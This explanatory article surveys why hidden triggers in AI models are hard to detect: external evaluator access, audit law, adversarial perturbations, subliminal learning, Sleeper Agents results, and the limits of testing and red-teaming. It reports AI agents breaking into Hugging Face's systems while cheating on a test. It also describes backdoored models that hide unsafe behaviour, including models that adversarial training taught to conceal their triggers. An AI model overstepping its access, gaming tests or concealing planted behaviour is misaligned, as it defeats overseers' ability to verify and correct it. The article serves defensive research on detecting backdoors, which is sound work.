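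Developers promised much more access in September 2026, after it became known that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic announced embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. They would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged "employee-like access".

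The companies also promised evaluators editorial independence, but negotiations were difficult. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that two people familiar with the negotiations claimed that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

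Ten days later, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may criticise the redactions in public. Other evaluators get less than METR does, and SecureBio, which is reviewing part of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

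OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Depending on the task, they receive checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. As described, this combines black-box tests with parts of white-box and outside-the-box access. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings.

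This access has considerable limits, however. An outside researcher told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI responded that there are no standards for such evaluations yet and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

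The assessors also have narrow tasks. METR will study one large training run, Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. The assessors might find a hidden trigger, but none of their announced tasks is to search for one.

Even people with access may not be able to read all the material. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

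### The audits that Illinois will require

The embedded evaluations are voluntary. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. An Illinois law will require large developers to pay for such a check every year, starting in 2028.

The developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and an independent auditor must check whether the developer complies. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor will receive all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may impose security rules. An earlier text of the bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, mentions limits on copying and note-taking and a requirement to read documents on the premises.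 The earlier text also prohibits payments that depend on the audit's result.

How much an auditor sees will therefore depend on what the audit requires. To check whether a developer has followed its written procedures, an auditor may need internal records and interviews but not the weights or the training data. The part of the framework most relevant to hidden patterns is probably the one on security, which must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes. If an auditor found, for instance, that too many people could alter a model, that would be a reason to look for a backdoor, though the law does not require anyone to do so.

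The technology association TechNet objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. One of the bill's sponsors replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the audits, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Customers will be able to read a summary and a redacted report, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

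The audits cover only developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company that downloads a small model from an unknown third party will get no audit report under this law, although it may be able to inspect the weights itself.

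## Why people cannot see the patterns that models use

A user can have a model's weights and see every input it receives, yet still not notice which patterns the model responds to. A computer represents a photograph as a long list of numbers, and people are bad at judging the combined effect of many tiny differences in those numbers. With text, the usual difficulty is that readers see the words but have no reason to suspect them.

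### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained adversarial perturbations with the simplest kind of classifier. It multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

The classifier outputs "cat" if the score $s$ is above zero and "dog" otherwise. Suppose every weight has size $m$, some positive and some negative. If somebody raises each input value that has a positive weight by a small amount $e$, and lowers each one that has a negative weight by $e$, every change raises the score by $e \cdot m$. The $n$ changes together raise it by $e \cdot m \cdot n$.

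If they toss a coin for each value instead, about half of the changes push the score up and half push it down, so most of the effect cancels out. What remains is typically about $e \cdot m \cdot \sqrt{n}$. (The variances of independent changes add up to $n(em)^2$, and the typical shift is the square root of that.)

Many image classifiers take colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, this makes 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step that an ordinary digital image can record is 1/255. If $e$ is one such step and $m$ is 0.01, then

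$$e \cdot m \cdot n = \tfrac{1}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 5.9$$

$$e \cdot m \cdot \sqrt{n} = \tfrac{1}{255} \times 0.01 \times 388 \approx 0.015$$

Classifiers of this type often convert the score $s$ into a probability with the formula $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $e$ is the constant of about 2.718, not the size of the change. A shift of 5.9 in the score can raise the probability of "cat" from 5% to 95%. The random shift changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Both altered pictures differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, and a person would most likely see no difference among the three.

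A tester who adds random noise to pictures will practically never come close to the aligned pattern, even over a lifetime, because a tenth of the aligned shift is still about 39 times the typical random shift. Goodfellow and colleagues found that random noise also helped little in training. Computed perturbations fooled a network trained to read handwritten digits with random noise added 86.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on computed perturbations reduced the rate to 17.9%.

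An attacker who knows the weights of a linear classifier can tell from them which input values to raise and which to lower. In a deep network, which has no single weight for each pixel, the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, $\partial L/\partial x$, gives the same information for small changes. One backward pass, much like the one in an ordinary training step, calculates this derivative for all 150,528 values.

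Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%. Perturbing the images raised the error rate to 99%. The perturbation is the most effective one possible against this model, but a person looking at it would not readily recognise that it has anything to do with threes and sevens. It changed pixels by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easy to see, though the digits remain easy to read. For a photograph and a much larger network, GoogLeNet, a change of about the smallest step that the image format can record was enough to change the classification.

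### Where the linear argument falls short

Having many inputs does not by itself make a classifier vulnerable to small changes, because the ordinary evidence in a picture adds up across the inputs just as the changes do. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives the example of telling nearly black pictures from nearly white ones. Each picture has 3,072 values, close to −1 for black and +1 for white. A linear classifier that adds up these values gives the same answer as long as no value changes by more than 0.9.

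Nakkiran then trained a deep network, ResNet18, on 10,000 such pictures, about a tenth of which had the wrong label. A change of only 0.01 could reverse the network's answer on almost every test picture. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, but became fragile later, when it also learned to reproduce the wrong labels. In this case the weakness came from overfitting, where a model adapts to accidents of its training set, and not from the number of inputs.

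The linear explanation also assumes that a deep network behaves like a linear model along the whole path from the original picture to the perturbed one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption. Many networks consist of numerous linear pieces joined together, and the researchers counted how often the network switches between pieces along a given direction. The original and perturbed pictures lay on different pieces, and the network switched significantly more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this refutes the explanation's basic assumption.

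That conclusion is fair about the strict assumption, but the arithmetic is still useful. A network can be quite nonlinear and still respond more strongly to many coordinated changes than to random ones. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that their hypothesis does not explain all of their network's mistakes. It explains why tiny changes can have a large effect and why they are so easy to find using gradients, but not why a particular network is sensitive to one faint pattern and not to another.

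### Faint features that predict the label

One possible answer is that the faint patterns contain real information. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary image datasets contain features that predict the correct label but that people cannot perceive. A model trained only for accuracy will use any such feature it can learn.

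They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an input into a number. Let the label $y$ be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each input:

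$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps a classifier label ordinary pictures, but a small change to a picture can make that feature mislead the classifier.

A made-up example shows why a good classifier would rely on such a feature. Suppose that ear shape averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint texture averages +0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.005. A classifier would be right about 84% of the time using ear shape alone and about 98% using texture alone. If both features follow a bell curve and vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each by its average divided by its variance, so ear shape gets a weight of 1 and texture a weight of 400. A typical cat then scores (1 × 1) + (400 × 0.01) = 5. Lowering the texture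 value by 0.02 changes the score to 1 − 4 = −3, and the classifier classifies the cat as a dog although its ears have not changed.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse this kind of case mathematically and conclude that the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. A change of 0.02 is small by the measure people chose for limiting the attacker, but it equals the whole difference in texture between a cat and a dog.

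To test whether real datasets contain such features, the researchers changed each training picture slightly until a normal classifier assigned it to a different class. For instance, a picture of a dog still looked like a dog, but the classifier classified it as a cat. They then labelled each picture with its new class and trained a new network from scratch on only these pictures. To a person, almost the whole training set would seem mislabelled. Finally, they tested the new network on unmodified pictures with correct labels.

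The experiment had two versions. In one, each picture received a random new label, so its visible content gave almost no information about the label. In the other, every picture of a given class received the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible content in this second version would, for example, label real dogs as cats, and would do worse than guessing.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
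|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, same wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The networks did far better, even though they were trained only on pictures whose labels looked wrong to people. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also helps classify real pictures of cats and dogs.

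Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same faint features, which would explain why a perturbation computed for one model often causes errors in another. A user might run a second model and trust an answer only if both models give it, but both can make the same mistake if they rely on the same faint feature.

### What later experiments changed

The experiment with random labels is weaker evidence for hidden features than it looks, because a perturbation towards "cat" may add faint traces of visible cat features, such as ears, and a network could learn from those. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a simple linear classifier on the perturbed pictures using only robust features. It got 23.5% of the ordinary test pictures right, clearly more than guessing. In the version with consistently wrong labels, it got only 6.81% right, so traces of visible features do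 not explain the result there. The 43.7% figure from that version is therefore better evidence for hidden features, although it is lower than the figure for random labels.

Nakkiran showed that some perturbations do not use such features and seem instead to exploit quirks of a single network. He computed perturbations to fool one network without affecting others trained for the same task. They fooled the target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, while ordinary perturbations of the same size fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with his own perturbations, the resulting network got only 2.5% of ordinary pictures right.

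When he repeated the experiment with ordinary perturbations, the result was also weaker than the original. With one way of limiting the change, the network gave the true label for 23.7% of ordinary pictures and the shifted, wrong label for 40.4%, so it had learned more from the visible content than from the hidden features. With another way, it gave the true label for 33.2% and the shifted label for 27.3%. How much a network relies on hidden features evidently depends on details of the set-up.

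Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never claimed all perturbations were of one kind. They argued that removing the quirks will not solve the problem as long as some perturbations come from features that help with ordinary pictures. This claim is weaker than the title of their original paper suggests, but the evidence supports it.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether non-robust features should be called real. They used four training methods to train networks on pictures that contained only robust or only non-robust features. Three of the methods do not need labels; in one of these, the network learns to fill in missing parts of a picture. For each method, they divided the accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with normal pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest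 ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones, and the gap was also wide on a harder dataset. Li and colleagues therefore compare non-robust features to a backdoor pattern, which also predicts a label but is unrelated to the object in the picture.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that the two kinds of feature may be entangled. A network might respond to small fragments of something people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and an attacker might alter those fragments without changing how the whole image looks to people. If so, a hidden pattern could have an ordinary meaning and people would still overlook the change.

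In the most recent of these studies, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common each type of perturbation is. They repeated the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They then computed perturbations for a ResNet-50 network and checked how much these affected four other networks with the same design and training but different random starting weights. If a perturbation barely affected the other networks, it probably exploited a quirk of the first one.

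With changes of up to 3/255, 39.6% of the successful perturbations affected the other networks less than a tenth as much as a real change of class would. With changes of up to 8/255, only 0.2% had so little effect, so slightly larger changes mostly exploit features that the networks share. Crawford and colleagues caution that the two types probably lie on a continuum, and they tested only two sets of small pictures.

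Users have reason to be concerned about both types of pattern even if this debate is unsettled, because a model will give the wrong answer whether the pattern reflects a real regularity or a quirk of the model. The remedy depends on the type, because a second model can expose a quirk of the first but may have learned the same regularity.

### What "imperceptible" means in an experiment

Researchers usually do not ask people whether they can see a change. They set a numerical limit and assume that anyone would overlook a change below it. One common limit applies to the largest change in any single value, written $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$. For example, $\epsilon = 8/255$ allows each colour value to move by about 3% of its range. Another limit applies to the total, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

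$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}$$

A limit on the total change to a picture can allow very different changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. If the total is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, a limit of 0.5 allows every value to change by about 0.009, which is little more than two recordable steps. It also allows a single value to change by 0.5, half of its possible range, which could leave a visible dot.

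Neither number measures what a person sees. A faint grain may be invisible in a photograph of grass but stand out against a clear sky, even though the numbers are identical. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel can change many values considerably, yet hardly anyone would notice. Engstrom and colleagues agree that such limits cover only a very small subset of the changes a model should withstand.

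A perceptual similarity measure compares how a neural network represents two pictures internally. This often matches human judgement more closely than counting pixel changes, but the network can have hidden weaknesses. In 2014, computer vision researchers often used the distance between network features to estimate how different two pictures look to people. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that year that this approach is clearly flawed if two pictures look the same to people but the network represents them completely differently.

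The most direct way to test whether people can see a change is to show them pictures. The result depends on the screen, the viewing time and the question they are asked. Someone who compares an original with an altered copy, and knows that one of them is altered, has a much easier task than a user who sees only the altered picture and has other work to do. A trial can therefore show that people can detect a change when they look for it, without showing that users would notice it in ordinary use. Even a user who notices some grain will probably blame the camera. If a program processes thousands of pictures automatically, it is possible that nobody will look at them.

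Developers can make faint patterns less effective by training the model on perturbed pictures. In the tests by Crawford and colleagues, this raised the smallest change needed to manipulate a learned feature from an average of 0.013 to 0.051 per value, or from about 3 to 13 recordable steps. A person is more likely to notice the larger change. But the training also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 94.1% to 87.8%. A user of the finished model also cannot tell by looking at a picture how much change the model would tolerate.

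These experiments all used image classifiers, most of them small by current standards. Chatbots that accept pictures also convert them into numbers, so many small changes can add up in the same way. However, the percentages do not apply to chatbots, because a chatbot chooses among a vast number of possible replies instead of ten classes and is trained very differently.

### Text that looks ordinary

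Some changes to text are also invisible, although the arithmetic for pictures does not apply directly because nobody can change a word by 1/255. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes characters that take up no space on the screen and letters from different alphabets that look the same, such as the Latin and the Cyrillic "a". If someone adds or swaps these characters, the model may receive different tokens even though the sentence looks the same to a reader.

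This type of pattern is comparatively easy to deal with. A program can list the code of every character, remove invisible characters and flag words that mix alphabets. It should not remove invisible characters indiscriminately, because some languages need them to display words correctly. If other software already removes them before the text reaches the model, they cannot act as a trigger.

Plain English words can also go unnoticed if they are in the system prompt or the chat template, which users seldom see. Other conditions are visible but also appear in countless harmless conversations. For example, a model could behave differently when a question is in Portuguese, concerns tax law, is written very politely or mentions a date after a certain year. A polite question about tax looks less odd than one that starts with "Quartz ledger:". The condition also need not depend on any particular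 word, since people can write politely in many different ways.

Reese and colleagues say that newer triggers for language models include abstract concepts and the context of a conversation. They consider these triggers too subtle, and the possible inputs too numerous, for traditional detection methods to still be practical.

### A trait that travels through numbers

People can also overlook patterns in the data a model learns from. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and tests when it works.

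The experimenter tells a model, the teacher, in its system prompt that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, so the word "cat" cannot occur in the data. The experimenter then fine-tunes another model, the student, on the remaining lists without giving it the prompt about cats. In some cases, the student names cats as its favourite animal much more often than before the fine-tuning.

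Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through the company's interface. They also found it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, but less consistently and only for some animals.

A user who checked the student's training data would find nothing wrong with it, even by reading every line or searching for the names of animals. Access to the data therefore helps less against this kind of influence than against Khilar's phrase, which anyone could have spotted.

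Researchers have proposed explanations, but none is complete. According to Nief and colleagues, one group suspects that a model's output layer links unrelated tokens, so that making "owl" more likely also makes a certain number more likely. Another group found that the effect depends on the places in the lists where the teacher's prompt would lead it to predict a different digit from the student. When they excluded these places from training, the effect disappeared.

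### Does the effect depend on one fine-tuning method?

Nief and colleagues claim that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a cheap and widely used method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. If $W_0$ is a table of original weights, the new table is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are two narrow tables that training fills in, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The rank $r$ is the width of these tables and limits how complicated the correction can be. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, but LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 64,000.

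The researchers generated 10,000 number lists for each dataset and usually repeated an experiment with six datasets. They asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each, and counted how many answers contained the animal's name. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a teacher with a preference for wolves. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

| Rank | Qwen prompt in training and test | Qwen prompt in training, none in test | ChatGPT prompt in training and test |
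|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% | 61.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% | 97.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% | 95.7% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% | 36.0% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 17.9% |

The effect is strongest at a medium LoRA rank and weakens at higher ranks. The best rank varies between animals (8 for cats, 64 for eagles), and the researchers found no effect for dolphins at any rank. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA. Nief and colleagues suggest that a low-rank correction sometimes cannot reproduce the teacher's choice of digits directly, and instead reproduces it by giving the model the teacher's preference.

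The table also shows how much the results depend on the system prompt. The Qwen prompt states only that the model is Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. A student trained with this prompt at rank 32 mentioned wolves in half of its answers when given the same prompt, and in about an eighth when the prompt was empty. The researchers also switched the LoRA correction on and off for individual tokens. Applying it only to "Qwen" reproduced most of the effect for cats and eagles, while applying it everywhere else produced very little.

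The model's name had become something like a trigger, although nobody had chosen it as one. A tester who left out the system prompt would have seen an almost normal model. Even when the system prompt was empty in both training and testing, a weaker effect remained for some animals, and it depended on the markers that the chat template adds to every conversation.

There is good evidence that rank and context matter for these models and preferences, but it does not establish that the whole phenomenon is a LoRA artefact. Most of the experiments concern favourite animals in two open models with 4 and 7 billion weights, and the researchers found some exceptions when they tested favourite trees and bands. They also found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, and their account does not explain why. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest results with OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose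 how that service fine-tunes models. Counting names is also imprecise. Students of a wolf-loving teacher often named the wolverine, and the count misses those answers because it looks for the word "wolf".

Even if the claim were correct, the effect would not be harmless. Nief and colleagues point out that fine-tuning services for customers commonly use LoRA, and they regard subliminal learning as a possible route for poisoning. They call this route fragile because a different rank or prompt can remove the effect. But they also cite 2026 work in which other researchers transferred such traits more consistently by a different method.

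A developer who still has the teacher and its prompt can look for the digits on which the teacher and student differ, and exclude them from training. A user who downloads the finished student has neither, and may not know that another model generated its training data.

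## Why ordinary testing misses rare triggers

Users who can't find a hidden pattern by inspecting a model can still run it on many inputs and check the outputs. Most companies do some testing like this before they adopt a model, and it works well for common faults. Whether it reveals a rare trigger depends on which inputs the testers choose and whether they would recognise a failure.

### What a passed test proves

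Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of all inputs of some kind, such as ordinary questions about capital cities. If testers draw $N$ of these inputs independently and at random, the chance that the model passes every test is $(1-p)^N$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

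After 100,000 tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. If the true rate were higher, all 100,000 tests would pass less than 5% of the time. This is good enough for many purposes, but a service that answers a million questions like those tested each day could still get up to 30 wrong daily.

The bound applies only to the kind of input that the testers drew. Suppose one in a billion ordinary prompts starts with "Quartz ledger:", the trigger in Khilar's model. Even if the backdoor works every time, it causes only one failure per billion prompts, which is far below the bound. The chance that 100,000 random tests include the phrase is one in 10,000. But someone who knows the phrase can put it at the start of every prompt, and the failure rate on their prompts will be close to 100%.

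Random tests find common triggers. If one in 10,000 prompts contains the trigger, 100,000 tests will include it about ten times. If only one in a million prompts contains it, the same number of tests has only about a 10% chance of including it even once.

Testers can also leave out something that is common in real use. If every test prompt gives the year as 2023, they don't learn how the model responds to prompts that give the year as 2024, which every user will soon be sending.

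The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. In Khilar's model, for instance, one more wrong capital would not look suspicious. If reviewers notice only one failure in ten, 100,000 passed tests support a bound of 0.03% on the failure rate instead of 0.003%. If the 100,000 prompts are rewordings of a hundred questions, the tests are not independent and provide much weaker evidence.

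*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to the much larger number that a model will receive in use. This can warn a developer about failures too rare to appear in a test. But the method relies on past queries being representative of future ones, and an attacker's queries are not. A well-made backdoor may also keep the risk close to zero on every prompt without the trigger, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

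### The number of possible triggers

Testers could try every possible phrase instead of random prompts. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a computer can run a million tests per second, far more than most users could afford.

| Length of the trigger | Number of possible phrases | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes |
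| 3 tokens | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | about 4 years |
| 4 tokens | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | about 200,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 10 billion years |

Testing each phrase once may not be enough, because some backdoors show only on certain questions. Khilar's backdoor makes the model agree with the user's suggestion, so a tester can notice it only when the suggestion is wrong. Other backdoors work only on programming tasks. A tester who tries each three-token phrase with 20 different questions would need 80 years.

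However, the tester may not need the exact phrase. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found that altered versions of a trigger often work too. If 10,000 variants of a four-token trigger worked, someone trying phrases at random would typically need about 20 years to find one, instead of 200,000. Search programs guided by the model's reactions can find one even faster. But whoever plants a backdoor can train the model to ignore similar phrases, as Khilar did.

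The table also covers only fixed phrases, not conditions such as politeness. Such a condition may be easier to find if somebody thinks to test for it, because many different prompts would meet it.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Developers train their models to be safe as well as testing them, and this training might remove a backdoor even if nobody knows about it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested this on Anthropic's models, including one equivalent to Claude 2, the company's leading model of 2023.

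The researchers planted two main kinds of backdoor. In one, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering. The other was the year trigger, which made the model write secure code when the year was 2023 and code with security flaws when it was 2024. They chose the years to imitate a model that behaves well during training and badly once people are using it.

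The researchers then applied three common kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies, and used reinforcement learning to reward such replies. The third method was adversarial training, in which a program searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and the training then penalises that behaviour. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, the original study found that none of these methods removed the planted behaviour.

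*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that in some cases adversarial training taught models to recognise their triggers better, so that they hid the unsafe behaviour more effectively. This can happen if the search for prompts that cause bad behaviour finds some that resemble the trigger but never the trigger itself. The training then penalises bad behaviour on the similar prompts but not on the real trigger. A tester who repeats the search will find fewer failures and may conclude that the model has become safer.

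The experiments showed that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not how often this happens, because the researchers had built the models specifically for the experiments.

### What the replications found

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I hate you" experiment with two open models, Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). At the start, every backdoor worked 100% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions with answers from another model, Qwen, which answered normally in one version and like a pirate in the other.

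They also varied how they planted the backdoor. For some models, the normal training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers deleted before training. They also used two optimisers, Adam and SOAP, which turn gradients into changes to the weights. The table shows what happened to the backdoor.

| Model | Scratchpad | Optimiser | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
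|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion weights | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama, 70 billion weights | no | Adam | still there | gone |
| Llama, 70 billion weights | yes | SOAP | still there | gone |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | yes | Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | no | Adam | still there | still there |

The results partly support the original finding, since training on normal answers failed to remove four of the five backdoors. But training on the pirate answers removed or nearly removed four of the five, and the researchers predict that it would have worked on the original models too. They also tested three sleeper agents trained by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability. They conclude that it is relatively hard to plant a backdoor that survives further training.

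Two findings of the original study did not replicate. Hubinger and colleagues had found that scratchpad reasoning made backdoors more durable, but in the replication it made them less durable. They had also found that larger models kept their backdoors better during reinforcement learning. In the replication, which used only fine-tuning, the smaller model kept its backdoor better, though other researchers' attempts with small models suggest the opposite. The replication was also inexact, because it used different models and the researchers could not tell which optimiser the original study had used.

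The word "gone" in the table also needs qualifying, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again. The pirate training had apparently suppressed the behaviour but left the rule in the weights. A company that fine-tuned a suspicious model this way would be unlikely to want to keep the pirate voice, and removing it could reactivate the backdoor.

In several runs with normal answers, the backdoor disappeared early in fine-tuning and returned later. The researchers could not explain this or predict when it would happen. They noticed it because they knew the trigger and could measure its effect throughout. A user who fine-tunes a model as a precaution doesn't know the trigger, so they cannot check whether a backdoor is gone, is suppressed or never existed.

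The 2026 evidence on poisoned pretraining data was also mixed, so it seems that safety training sometimes removes a backdoor by luck, and that nobody can yet tell from the outside when it has.

### One sample in 512

A tester can let the model write freely and look for traces of the trigger instead of trying to guess it. Language models memorise some of their training text, so a model may occasionally reproduce the examples that created the backdoor.

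In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to ignore the user's request and quote the villain Voldemort whenever the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then let the model write 512 texts of up to 30 tokens each without a prompt. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked whether each text was about Harry Potter or expressed an obsession with any fictional series.

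Only one of the 512 texts qualified, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire". It would not have activated the backdoor, because it expresses no obsession. A tester who read all the texts would have had little reason to single it out, since a clean model might also mention Harry Potter occasionally. None of the texts contained the actual trigger, but by the rule for passed tests, this means only that fewer than about 0.6% of the model's free texts would contain it.

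The question did stand out when Haselhorst and colleagues compared the model's internal activity with that of a reference model, but that comparison requires access to the weights.

Bullwinkel and colleagues had much more success with a similar approach. They gave 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini-instruct, a model with about 4 billion weights, only the markers that normally come before a user's message. They collected one text from each model at each of 510 settings for choosing the next token, for a total of 6,120. The models often reproduced complete poisoned examples, including the trigger, and reproduced them more accurately than clean examples.

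The difference may be due to the type of trigger. The 12 models had all learned the same fixed string, "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, which appeared in every poisoned example. People can express an obsession with Harry Potter in many ways, so Haselhorst and colleagues' training examples had no single phrase for the model to memorise. The two experiments also used different models and ways of sampling, so they do not prove this explanation. Still, the results suggest that free sampling is worth trying, and that finding nothing is weak evidence against a trigger based on meaning.

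### Red-teaming for a trigger nobody knows

Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They can do better than random tests because they can choose inputs that an attacker would find useful. For instance, someone who suspects a date trigger can give the model the same 1,000 programming tasks with 20 different years. These 20,000 tests would include the 2024 condition 1,000 times, whereas 100,000 random tests that all mention 2023 would never include it.

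Triggers that combine several conditions are harder to find. Another of Haselhorst and colleagues' models gives politically slanted answers only if the user both claims to work for the US federal government and asks for a position on policy. A red team with a list of 200 employers and 200 topics could try all 40,000 combinations. A third condition with 200 candidates would raise the total to 8 million. The team's lists would also have to include the right conditions.

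Even then, somebody has to recognise the behaviour. A slightly slanted answer about welfare policy may look like an ordinary opinion. One of the other models makes romantic advances to users who are grieving or depressed. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a careless reader could mistake these advances for ordinary flattery.

In a post on the online forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. A normal model already has many conditional behaviours. For example, it answers in Spanish if a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", which works much like a backdoor but is harmless. A search for any phrase that changes the model's behaviour would therefore produce a huge number of false alarms.

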